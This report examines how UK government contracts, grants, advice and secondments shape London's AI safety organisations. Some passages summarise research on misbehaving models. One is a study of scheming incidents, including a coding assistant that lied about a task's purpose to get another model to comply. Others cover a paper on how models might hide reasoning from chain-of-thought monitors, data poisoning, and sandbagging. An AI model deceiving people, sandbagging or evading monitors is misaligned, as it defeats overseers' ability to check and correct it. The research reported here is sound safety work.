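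It would also reduce that group's reliance on a single philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project's £27 million is roughly three times that, but spread over more than a year. AISI recommended that projects last six months to two years, so most of this money will probably run out by early 2028.

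## Advice, joint research and movement of staff

In October 2023 DSIT and the Ada Lovelace Institute signed a one-year partnership agreement that involved no money. Ada agreed to comment on a document for the department's AI regulation team and to be available for general advice on AI policy. Much of the contact between the government and London's safety organisations works this way, with each side giving staff time and getting information, contacts or credibility in return.

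### Policy advice

Ada Lovelace Institute's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) sets out the terms unusually clearly. DSIT got specialist comments without a procurement, and a permanent free licence to use any new intellectual property from the project. In effect, the Nuffield Foundation, which funds Ada, paid for the advice. Ada kept ownership of its work and got direct access to the officials writing the policy. The two sides also planned to announce that Ada was advising the DSIT team, which would help Ada show its funders that officials listen to it.

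The agreement was not legally binding, and either side could end it with a month's notice. Under a stricter clause, a serious security breach would end or suspend it immediately. The examples of such breaches included using social media to publish information that might bring either organisation into disrepute. Read literally, that could cover a harsh post about the department. There is no sign that DSIT used the clause to silence Ada. Ada's associate director Michael Birtwistle commented publicly when the government set out its plans for AI regulation in February 2024, and IAPP's *With whitepaper response UK takes more hands off AI approach* contrasted his reaction with a warmer one from techUK.

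Before it had any agreement, the Ada Lovelace Institute was already advising the government in public. Its July 2023 briefing, *Regulating AI in the UK*, made 18 recommendations to ministers and the Taskforce about a white paper published that March. Policy institutes often respond to published proposals or send written evidence to parliamentary committees. Anyone can do this, and the public can usually read the result. Advisers who take part in a private review get a closer hearing, but outsiders can check less of what they say.

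Institutes also write papers for officials on their own initiative. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), for example, writing for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and the Alan Turing Institute, offered the government a framework for its approach to AI risk. CLTR could afford to advise for free because it had philanthropic funding, including more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by mid-2022.

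The AI Security Institute (AISI) funded a paper by Epoch AI, an American research group, on why AI researchers disagree about how soon AI will automate their work, and on how to test AI for the relevant abilities. AISI gained ideas for evaluations from the work, which also brought Epoch income and a government audience. The funding is not among the 20 published contracts described above.

### Secondments

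A secondment places an adviser inside a department for a limited time, usually while they remain employed elsewhere. The department gets skills it would struggle to hire quickly, and the adviser's employer gains contacts and learns how officials make decisions.

The best-documented secondments to DSIT came from organisations outside the safety cluster. openDemocracy found that the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology had both sent senior staff there. The Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant leading the government's AI programme and immediately seconded them back to their old job. Faculty seconded a mid-level employee for four months from October 2024.

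London's safety organisations may have lent the government other staff. The Cabinet Office collects the names of organisations that lend staff to departments, where it can get them, but in January 2026 the minister Anna Turley refused to release them. She said there were so few records that they could identify individuals (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026). The price of a small DSIT contract is therefore easier to find than the name of an organisation that has lent the department staff for free.

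### What happened to one recommendation

In 2024 Shaffer Shane, a policy manager at CLTR, recommended that DSIT set up a system for reporting AI incidents. It would start with the most urgent gap and could eventually collect all the reports that British regulators receive. The proposal followed the example of aviation and medicine, where people report accidents and errors so that others can learn from them. According to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*, CLTR argued that a central hub would speed up investigations and give early warning of larger harms.

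In September 2025, CLTR warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied heavily on voluntary commitments from companies (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). By April 2026, Britain still had no effective system for reporting AI incidents, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

The government did fund part of the idea, as a research project. AISI's Challenge Fund paid CLTR, one of its few known recipients, to build a prototype "observatory" and write up the results. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that a model's users or developers do not share) and related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

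The researchers collected posts on X that included a screenshot of, or a link to, a conversation with an AI system. After a first screening left 183,420 posts, a language model scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 5. They then merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents from the five months to mid-March 2026. In one, a coding assistant could not get another company's model to transcribe a video, so it falsely presented the task as help for people with impaired hearing.

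Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed screening rose only 1.7-fold. This does not show that models became more inclined to scheme, because people were also using more AI agents and may have become better at documenting what went wrong. About three-quarters of the incidents had the lowest qualifying score, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell scheming from a simple failure to follow instructions.

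AISI gained evidence from everyday use that its own tests cannot provide. CLTR gained the means to test an idea it had promoted for at least a year. The result falls well short of the 2024 proposal because it relies on what people choose to post on one website, and nobody is required to report anything. The paper also recommends that AI safety institutes invest in this kind of monitoring, so CLTR was in part advising its funder to spend more on CLTR's own approach.

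### Joint research

In July 2025, AISI and Apollo Research jointly led the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). It examined whether people can catch a misbehaving model by reading its chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Tomek Korbak of AISI and Mikita Balesni of Apollo were equal first authors and handled correspondence, and the three senior authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six of the 41 authors worked at AISI and two at Apollo. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit the government to anything.

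They gave two reasons why this monitoring might work. The first is that the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, has a fixed number of layers, and information can only move forward through them while the model produces a word. To carry out a longer series of steps, the model has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought and read them back. A model planning something difficult may therefore have to put some of the plan in writing. The second is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. In earlier experiments, some had written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their task.

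Developers could easily lose this advantage. If they reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to hide its real reasons. Heavy training that rewards only correct answers could make the reasoning drift away from readable English, and some new designs let a model reason without words. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how well they can monitor each model, publish the results and consider them before release. They also warned that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. The paper is an argument based on earlier research, with no new experiments.

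AISI and Apollo both gained from working together. AISI cannot order companies to preserve readable reasoning, so it helps when their senior researchers sign the recommendation. Apollo, a small organisation, helped lead work that reached most major developers. AISI has since continued with the subject. In late 2025 it agreed a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers chain-of-thought monitoring (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*), and in May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

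AISI also worked with the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to create a hidden weakness. In October 2025 AISI reported that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. Beaumont, AISI's director, called the study the largest to date of this kind of attack.

### Reviewing the International AI Safety Report

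The International AI Safety Report involves more of London's organisations than any single joint paper. Mila employs writers for it under its contract with DSIT, and nine AISI staff worked in the secretariat for the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Chairing the report takes Bengio 26 days a year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

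Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then combines the chapters and sends the full draft to three groups: a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior academic advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers consider the comments and decide what to change, so reviewers have no veto. An organisation listed as a reviewer does not necessarily agree with the text.

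Five of the 30 civil society reviewers belong to London's policy and research community, and Advai reviewed the draft as a company. Several London organisations also had someone in the writing group.

| Organisation | Reviewed the draft | Member of the writing group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Yes | None |
| Alan Turing Institute | Yes | Vasilios Mavroudis |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Yes | Richard Moulange |
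| GovAI | Yes | Sam Manning |
| Royal Society | Yes | None |
| Advai | Yes | None |
| Apollo Research | No, but its co-founder Marius Hobbhahn reviewed informally | Charlotte Stix |
| Demos | No | Elizabeth Seger |
| ARIA | No | Nicole Wheeler |

Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, also reviewed the draft, as did Deloitte.

A reviewer can correct mistakes about its own field and point out research the writers missed. The government gets a better report without hiring all these specialists. But three organisations reviewed a draft that their own colleagues had helped write, so their comments were less independent than they might look in a list of separate institutions. The effect on policy is also indirect, because the report summarises evidence and makes no specific recommendations.

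### Staff moving in and out of AISI

The early recruits of the AI Security Institute (AISI) included leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and its *Our Research Agenda* describes hiring mainly from leading companies and universities. Some staff have also come from the policy institutes. Jade Leung, now AISI's vice-chair, helped set up GovAI in Oxford and then worked at OpenAI before joining the government.

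Others have left AISI for outside organisations, including Jay Bailey, who is at Arcadia Impact. Peter Wallich advised on AI risk at AISI and then joined the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit, where he develops programmes and mentors researchers in Britain and the United States, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Former staff know what AISI needs and how it works, which helps organisations that want to work with it.

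Training programmes connect the government and the independent organisations before people have permanent jobs. Arcadia runs LASR Labs, which is separate from the government's similarly named Laboratory for AI Security Research. Participants spend 13 weeks at the LISA office in London, working in teams of three or four to produce a research paper. They receive £15,000 for living expenses, equivalent to £60,000 a year. Recent supervisors have included three AISI researchers and one from Apollo, and both organisations have hired former participants. LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security.

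Supervising a team lets AISI get research done with few resources and see how possible recruits work. The participants get experience and a published paper. AISI is only one of several employers nearby, so people who move to London for it, or whom it turns down, may later work for a small nonprofit. A large public employer can therefore increase the number of specialists available to everyone.

The government can also hire people whom small groups cannot replace. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a research manager on alignment at £49,000 to £145,000 a year (*Research Manager*). The advertisement mentioned "direct lines to No. 10", an attraction that few nonprofits can match. One person at the top of that range would have used up 40% of Arcadia's three-month budget for its evaluation project that autumn. AISI is large enough to lose a specialist with little disruption,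 whereas a group of ten that loses its only biologist may have to turn down biology work until it finds another.

There are no public figures for how many people have moved from AISI to London's small groups or from those groups to AISI, so it is unclear whether AISI has given them more specialists than it has taken.

### Influence without payment

Access to the government can affect an organisation as much as money does, because a nonprofit that loses a grant can apply to another funder, but only the government can offer an official's attention or a joint project with AISI. Donors may also judge a policy institute by its contacts in government, so an institute that loses access, perhaps after criticising a department, could lose funding.

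The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses this kind of influence openly. It publishes its research priorities partly to "galvanise other research bodies around this work" and invites possible collaborators to get in touch. This gives a small group that wants a joint paper a reason to pick a subject on AISI's list, even if AISI never pays the group.

However, the timing of the London cases mostly suggests that the organisations influenced the government rather than the reverse. Ada published its recommendations three months before DSIT signed the agreement with it. CLTR proposed incident reporting in 2024, before the Challenge Fund existed, and AISI later paid for a version of CLTR's idea. CLTR also criticised the government's emergency powers in a publication eight weeks after applications to that fund closed, so seeking government money did not stop it from criticising the government. Apollo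 had studied deceptive models since it was founded, and the paper it led with AISI was about the same problem.

Policy institutes exist largely to change what governments do, and donors fund them for that purpose. Meeting officials and sitting on review panels are part of their job, so such contact alone is weak evidence that the government has captured them.

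## Whether government demand changed what the organisations work on

Government demand turned a London safety organisation towards testing or policy if the organisation now does more of that work, and less of something else, than it would have done without the government as a customer. Nobody can observe what it would have done otherwise, so the evidence has to come from comparisons.

The best evidence that government demand changed an organisation's work would be a change that came after its first dealings with the government, matched what officials were asking for, and did not happen in similar groups without such a customer. An earlier plan to do the same work, or another customer who wanted it, would count against that explanation. The main difficulty is selection, because if AISI hires a group that already tests models, the group's history will include both testing and government money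 even if the money changed nothing. Growth also makes the effect harder to judge, since a group that takes on extra staff for government work may not give up any other work.

### Apollo Research

When it launched on 29 May 2023, Apollo Research (2023) planned technical work on deception by AI models, using behavioural evaluations to test what a model does and interpretability research to study its inner workings. The interpretability research would cover superposition, in which a network packs several concepts into the same neurons and so becomes hard to interpret. Apollo also planned to audit frontier models for their developers and help officials draft rules on auditing. In a longer version of the announcement, Apollo said it expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test, so evaluators would eventually have to look inside them.

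The plan therefore included testing and policy from the start. The founders could have had a government customer in mind, because ministers had announced the Taskforce a month earlier. But they did not mention the Taskforce, and a team of eight with starter funding and a detailed agenda had probably been forming for more than a month.

The Frontier AI Taskforce announced Apollo as a partner in autumn 2023. This is the first known link between them, though they were already working together by then. For the Bletchley summit, Apollo built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived its user. Apollo's founding plan had included such demonstrations as a way to influence lawmakers. The government provided an audience and a deadline, so it mainly affected when Apollo did this work.

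AISI then became a customer. Apollo Research (2024) reported in its first-year review that AISI had contracted it to develop deception evaluations. Neither government register lists such a contract under Apollo's name, probably because Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor, signed on its behalf. The most likely match is the January 2024 order for evaluation tasks, the only published AISI contract with Rethink Priorities that began before the review. But that order may have been for another project, because Rethink Priorities sponsored six others in 2023, including the research group Epoch.

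At that stage the government work had not obviously displaced other work. Apollo had grown from seven full-time staff to 15 in about eight months, and its interpretability team had published three papers. Apollo's focus narrowed later. It had tried to build a new interpretability framework and method in about nine months, and the method gave mostly negative results. Lee Sharkey, a co-founder who had supervised much of the interpretability research, moved to Goodfire, where his team continues that research, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. By November 2026, Apollo Research's *About Apollo* described the year's work as a science of scheming, advice to governments and a tool for monitoring AI agents, but did not mention interpretability, which had been half of the original technical agenda.

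This is the one clear loss, and government demand is a poor explanation for it, because AISI also wanted to study what happens inside models. Its 2025 research agenda includes work on detecting deception from a model's internal activity. A disappointing project and a co-founder's departure are simpler explanations.

### Advai and Faculty

Advai has no period without government money for comparison, because it started in 2020 and the Defence and Security Accelerator, a Ministry of Defence body that funds new technology, began paying for its projects that same year. The UK government's *Breaking AI to Make it Better* describes the first projects as work on ways to attack and defend software that interprets images or language. Advai later worked on printed patterns that confuse a camera system, so that a drone might mistake a van for a tree. The government has an interest in presenting its investment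 as a success, but Advai's chief executive, David Sully, also traced the company's technology back to this early support.

Advai had been in the business of looking for weaknesses in AI for three years when it announced its partnership with the Frontier AI Taskforce in October 2023. Its focus on large language models was new. The Taskforce probably pushed Advai further towards them, although Advai's early defence projects had already covered language software and most of the AI industry was also turning to large language models.

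The Ministry of Defence has remained the more visible influence on Advai. In November 2025 it announced that Advai would help build a platform where suppliers can test and demonstrate AI systems for military use, according to DSEI Gateway News' *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers*. Advai is also one of five suppliers, alongside Capgemini and Deloitte, named on Find a Tender in a £17.5 million award for technical support to the Defence AI Centre. Government shaped Advai a great deal, but most of that influence came from defence and began before AISI existed.

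Faculty had worked with the government for nearly a decade when the Taskforce hired it, according to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023). It had helped the NHS build an early warning system for COVID-19 and the Home Office detect online propaganda from Islamic State. The Taskforce instead asked it how much a language model could help a novice do harm and how far future models might increase that risk.

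Testing frontier models was an addition to Faculty's work. It needs some of the same skills as detecting propaganda with a classifier, but it is a different service. Faculty now offers safety research to governments, frontier developers and private companies. AISI helped to establish that business, though Faculty's commercial ties to OpenAI could have led it into this work anyway. There is no sign that Faculty gave up other work to do this. Its defence unit grew over the same years, and AISI was only a small customer.

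### Two policy institutes

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) says it was founded to support policymakers, so government demand cannot have turned it towards policy. CLTR mostly recommended policies and ways to manage risk before it received a Challenge Fund grant, its first known money from AISI. The grant turned it towards measurement by paying for its study of scheming incidents.

CLTR chose the subject, but AISI partly shaped the form of the work, since the fund paid for research and not for the state-run reporting system that CLTR had proposed. The fund made it a condition that the work would not otherwise happen, which suggests that the grant made a difference. But applicants have an incentive to say that they need the money, and CLTR had other funding. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to it of £4 million over three years for general support and offered to match up to £3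 million raised elsewhere. Even the largest Challenge Fund award was a small fraction of that.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's formal tie to the government involved no payment, which makes it a useful comparison. Before its October 2023 agreement with DSIT, it mainly studied how data and AI affect society. It was defending that same subject against the government sixteen months later, when DSIT renamed AISI.

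### From "Safety" to "Security"

The renaming of AISI on 14 February 2025 is close to a natural experiment, because the institute changed its stated priorities for reasons unconnected with any of its London suppliers. If government demand influences what these organisations work on, those that deal with AISI should have shifted their work towards the new priorities.

AISI's remit no longer covered bias or freedom of speech. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the creation of child sexual abuse images. Ten days later, Kyle (2025), then the DSIT secretary of state, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other DSIT programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. He also told AISI to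 take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed, and kept in its remit the risk that models might act dangerously without human direction.

Ministers played down the change. Kyle told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and Hogarth also said that the focus had been on security from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported. Their account is only partly right, because Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would study all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The Taskforce had also hired Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms, and made societal harm one of its four subjects for demonstrations at the Bletchley summit.

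The AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias but expanded its work on AI's other effects on society, so the critics who feared that such work would disappear were also only partly right. According to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the institute published a new research agenda on 6 May 2025. It listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. The last was new that year and covered dangers such as overreliance on AI, labour market disruption and unstable markets caused by interacting AI agents. One study of human influence used a game in which a detective chats with another player, who may be lying, and tries to work out their gender. An AI system can play either role. In April 2026 the institute published research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users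 what they want to hear.

A matching change is hard to find among the London organisations. Apollo published an analysis in 2025 of the risks when developers use powerful models internally, but it had announced that plan in May 2024, nine months before the renaming. Advai already worked in defence, and Faculty's defence unit had been growing for years. Ada objected to the change. Apollo now calls its monitoring product an "AI security tool", but in January 2026, almost a year after the renaming, it was still calling such tools "AGI safety products". The new wording therefore seems to have more to do with selling software to companies than with AISI's new name.

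The contracts show little effect either. DSIT described none of AISI's published orders from May 2025 to January 2026 as work on fraud or abuse images. The new team did its early testing with partners inside government. It asked various models for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. Such work created few openings for outside suppliers.

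The grants fit the claim better. The Systemic AI Safety Grants, which came before the renaming, covered effects on society, while the Challenge Fund, which opened a month after it, concentrated on security. But this mostly shows that AISI chose different recipients. Evidence of influence would be the same researchers switching from societal effects to security, and there is no known case of that in London.

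The renaming has a serious weakness as a test of government influence. Neither Faculty's nor Advai's published contracts had been for work on bias, so neither company had anything to drop when AISI stopped focusing on bias. The political mood was also changing. In the same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. A London group that became more interested in security that year might have been responding to this wider change. The absence of a visible shift is therefore modest evidence against strong government influence.

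### Other reasons to do the same work

Demand from AI developers is the most important rival explanation for what Apollo works on. By May 2024 Apollo had tested OpenAI's fine-tuning system before its release and advised another developer on the part of its safety policy about deception. It tested OpenAI's o1 that year, and in 2025 it ran evaluations for what it calls all the major laboratories. Apollo's published history names the British government only in the entry for 2023. That history is publicity and omits the paper on readable reasoning that Apollo led with AISI, but it indicates which customers Apollo now wants to be known for.

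The demand affected Apollo's legal form. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and cited "quickly growing market demand" that it could not meet as a nonprofit. It raised money from investors, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build a product for monitoring coding agents. In 2023 the founders had said that they would ideally rely on philanthropic or public money, because they were wary of the incentives that come with selling audits. The British government did not offer Apollo enough work to turn it into a public testing contractor, if it wanted to.

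Governments may be partly responsible for developers' demand. A company that expects AISI to test its next model has a reason to find embarrassing problems first, and could hire Apollo to look for them. This indirect effect is plausible and might be larger than the effect of any government contract, but nobody has measured it.

Philanthropic funding came before either kind of customer. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy's grant record *Apollo Research* listed a start-up grant of $1,535,480 for work on interpretability, deception detection and AI governance. Apollo had announced the same subjects in May, so the grant looks like support for an existing plan. Donors can still steer a field by declining to fund some plans, but their refusals are harder to find than their grants.

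Evaluations were also spreading beyond Britain. ARC Evals was already testing models in California, and Apollo's founders compared themselves with it when they launched. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven more national institutes set up in two years, in countries including the United States, Japan and India. Apollo joined the American institute's consortium and answered requests for advice from Singapore and a United Nations body. An evaluator founded in London in 2023 would have had potential public customers abroad even without demand from the British government.

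The founders' convictions best explain Apollo's choice of subject. Its team believed that deception was a crucial step in many routes to catastrophe, and Apollo has kept working on deception through changes of funder, customer and legal form. Market demand better explains why it now sells a monitoring tool.

### Influence on AISI's own agenda

Some of the overlap between Apollo's work and AISI's may come from Apollo's influence on the government. In autumn 2023, Apollo published recommendations for the new institute, which then had few researchers and no settled programme. The Taskforce also credited Apollo with helping it understand the risk of loss of human control, another of the four subjects for the summit demonstrations.

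AISI's 2025 agenda discusses sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, at length. AISI wanted tests for three versions of it. A model might misbehave too rarely for a short test to catch, wait until a date after testing should have finished, or recognise a test and deliberately do badly. To detect sandbagging, AISI planned to train simple detectors, known as linear probes, on models' internal activity and compare them with methods that use only behaviour. Apollo had proposed the same combination of behavioural and internal tests in May 2023.

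The resemblance does not prove that Apollo was the source. By September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce had recruited people with experience at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and its advisers included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. These people knew the same literature as Apollo's founders. The Taskforce had also made evaluations its mission before it announced any link with Apollo. Apollo's most likely contribution was to make deception a more prominent part of AISI's testing, while the institute was still new enough that a good demonstration could affect its programme.

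Faculty had a different opportunity through its secondment to DSIT, but what the employee changed there, if anything, is unknown.

### The argument that testing crowds out other work

Critics of the turn to testing worry that it takes time from other work. With 15 staff, Apollo had about 180 months of working time a year. If five people spent three months on a government order, that would take 8% of it, and probably a larger share of its best engineers' time. Fundamental research is the easiest work to postpone because no customer is waiting for it. Apollo did lose its interpretability agenda, but apparently for other reasons, and Sharkey's work continues at Goodfire.

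The complaint about societal harms is stronger. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Ada's Michael Birtwistle warned that the narrower remit could leave a range of harms unaddressed, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the change downgraded ethical considerations. In its full statement, carried by UKAuthority, Ada argued that the government was ignoring evidence that AI can amplify social and political biases, which appears in the International AI Safety Report that AISI itself supports.

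Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that the choice of word might matter because safety means preventing harm in general, whereas security usually implies an adversary. A benefits system that wrongly rejects disabled applicants does harm without any attacker, so a security institute may never think to test it. AI Now, an American research institute, objected to the closer partnership with defence scientists, arguing that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities that could themselves threaten national security.

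Testing may also take the place of regulation. A minister who can point to a respected institute may feel less need for a law, even though the institute cannot compel a developer to do anything. Evaluators have a commercial reason to support a law requiring outside audits, because it would bring them customers. They have less reason to support a law that stops companies from building certain models, since that would leave fewer models to test.

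Apollo promised in 2023 that if its tools proved inadequate for dangerous models, it would say so publicly and argue against building such models. In October 2026 its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse and proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception. Work on evaluations had evidently not stopped Apollo from making demands of policymakers, although it made these in Washington, where they posed less of a threat to its British customer.

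The Alignment Project supports research well outside routine testing, which is good evidence against the charge that AISI neglects fundamental research. It is weaker evidence about London's independent groups, because Arcadia Impact is the only one known to have received support from the project. AISI could be paying for fundamental work at universities while its orders push the independent groups towards testing.

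Continued criticism by policy institutes is also uneven evidence. Ada has its own endowed funder and receives no money from AISI, so its objections are to be expected. CLTR criticised the government soon after applying for a grant, which is stronger evidence. Neither example covers researchers who never started a project on bias because the jobs were in cyber evaluation. To settle that, someone would have to follow the careers of people leaving London's training programmes and compare the subjects they wanted to study with those they ended up studying, and no such study has appeared.

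### Grades for each organisation

The evidence supports a different conclusion for each organisation. For Advai and Faculty, the conclusion also depends on whether "the government" means AISI or the whole state.

| Organisation | First known government tie | Effect of government demand | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Taskforce partnership, autumn 2023 | Little effect on subject, some on the timing and amount of deception testing | Fairly high |
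| Advai | Defence funding, 2020 | Large effect from defence, small effect from AISI | High for defence, moderate for AISI |
| Faculty | Public sector work, about 2014 | AISI added frontier testing to a broad business | Moderate |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Policy advice, then an AISI grant from the 2025 round | One empirical project on a subject it had already chosen | Moderate |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Unpaid agreement with DSIT, October 2023 | No visible effect | Fairly high |

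Apollo's grade is the one most likely to need revision. In July 2025 DSIT gave Rethink Priorities UK the cyber and autonomy contract, worth up to £5 million, while Rethink Priorities was still Apollo's fiscal sponsor. If Apollo did most of that work, AISI was a far more important customer than its known dealings with Apollo suggest. This is doubtful because Apollo specialises in AI deception and half of the contract's title concerns cyber capabilities. Even if Apollo did do the work, the contract came two years after it set out to test frontier models.

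## What reliance on one national customer does to independence

A safety organisation can be independent of the government in some ways but not others. It is financially independent if it could survive without the government's money. It is free to publish if it can release its results without the government's permission, and free to criticise if it can object to government policy without losing work. It has independent access if it can obtain unreleased models without the government's help.

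A dominant customer can damage an organisation's finances without meaning to, by letting a contract lapse. To stop a report, it needs a legal right over the work, which DSIT usually has under its contracts. It can discourage criticism more easily, without making a threat, because managers already know who pays the salaries. Developers decide who sees a model before release, so the British government can only pass on the access they give it.

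### How long the money would last

Customer share, the fraction of yearly income that comes from one customer, measures how much income an organisation would lose if that customer left. The organisation's reserves determine how long it would have to find a replacement. For example, a hypothetical organisation has income and costs of £3 million a year and reserves of £750,000. If it lost a customer worth 50% of its income and kept spending at the same rate, its reserves would cover the shortfall of £125,000 a month for six months. If the customer was worth 20%, the shortfall would be £50,000 a month and the reserves would last 15 months.

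More generally, if reserves equal R months of costs and the lost customer supplied a share s of income, the reserves last R/s months. The invented organisation has three months of costs in reserve, so it could last six months after losing a customer that supplied half its income, or 15 months if the share was a fifth. Its managers would probably cut costs before the reserves ran out. But staff are usually an evaluation group's main cost, so cuts would probably mean dismissing specialists, who might be working for a developer by the time new money arrived.

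The government's financial year makes such gaps more likely. At least three of the 20 published contracts ended on its last day, 31 March. These were Rethink Priorities' first order in 2024 and the Smarter Society and Capgemini contracts in 2025. A fourth contract, for private cyber tasks, let either side leave on that date. If the invented organisation's 50% customer stopped paying on 31 March and signed a new contract that began on 1 September, the reserves would be down to £125,000 by the time work restarted. DSIT pays after the work is done, so the organisation would run out of money at the end of September, when it sent its first invoice.

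For comparison, Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports an average runway of nine months and a policy of never going below six. If runway has its usual meaning of how long an organisation could operate with no new income, Apollo could have lost half its income and lasted 18 months. But it would have reached its six-month minimum after six months, because it held only three months of costs above that minimum, the same as the invented organisation's entire reserve.

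### Estimates of real customer shares

Company accounts rarely show what share of an organisation's income comes from each customer. A small British company can usually file a balance sheet without an income statement, and fuller accounts tend to group income by type rather than by customer. Apollo Research's shares are even harder to work out because a fiscal sponsor received money on its behalf in its early years. Apollo reported that its 2024 income came from foundations, individual donors and commercial contracts with customers such as governments and AI companies, but did not give the amounts.

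The table gives rough estimates based on other figures, with currencies converted at $1.30 to the pound. For Apollo and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), it includes only one large philanthropic grant as other income, which probably overstates AISI's share.

| Organisation | Money from AISI | Compared with | AISI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | None | | 0% |
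| Faculty | £1.54 million in contracts that began in the year to March 2024 | Sales of £32 million | Under 5% |
| CLTR | At most £200,000, if paid in one year | £4 million over three years from Open Philanthropy | At most 13% |
| Apollo Research | £232,518, if the January 2024 order was for Apollo | Start-up grant of $1.54 million | About 16% |
| Arcadia Impact's evaluation project | £53,000 over three months | Project budget of £90,000 | 59% |
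| Rethink Priorities | £2.5 million to £5 million, if spread over two years | Core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 | Equal to 22–43% of the core budget |
| Advai | £122,870 in 2023 | Income unknown | No estimate possible |

Arcadia's figure is the highest, and its project is the clearest documented case of harm from relying on AISI. When AISI's budget tightened in 2025, the project lost staff time, and private donors covered only part of the gap. Arcadia as a whole depended less on AISI because it also runs the LASR Labs training programme. Stipends for every ten LASR participants cost £150,000, nearly as much as the £163,000 Arcadia expected from AISI over 11 months.

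Rethink Priorities might be the most dependent organisation in the table, but it is not in London. How much Advai relies on the state depends on whether one counts only AISI, which has published one small contract with it, or also the Ministry of Defence, which has been its customer since 2020 and could well supply most of its income. These estimates would be overturned only if Apollo did much of the work on Rethink Priorities' 2025 contract.

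### Publishing results and criticising the customer

Nobody has reported a case in which DSIT used its contractual control over publication to bury an inconvenient finding. This is only mildly reassuring, because a supplier bound by confidentiality could not easily complain. The control may also influence reports without being used, since a researcher who expects officials to reject a blunt conclusion may soften it in the first draft, leaving no record of the change.

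Ada and CLTR have also criticised government policy, but they had little or no AISI money at stake when they did. A better test of independence would be an organisation that spoke out while AISI paid for half its work. The nearest case is Arcadia, which told the public about AISI's budget squeeze while AISI was covering most of the costs of Arcadia's evaluation project. But Arcadia was asking for donations and did not criticise government policy, so this is a weak test too.

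Self-censorship would probably appear first in the choice of subject. An evaluator might criticise the developers freely and never examine whether AISI's own tests were any good. AISI partly countered that problem by paying SaferAI to review its risk assessment methods, although this made AISI a client of its reviewer too.

### The access dispute of September 2026

A supplier that tests unreleased models for AISI depends on developers sharing them with AISI first. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Politico report. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the same policy applied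 to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report.

Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI, so the September request threatened a second gap in AISI's access within a month (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). That was 17 days after Politico's story, the same length Cavanaugh and Camilleri give for the interruption, though the wait for Mythos 5.1 was longer.

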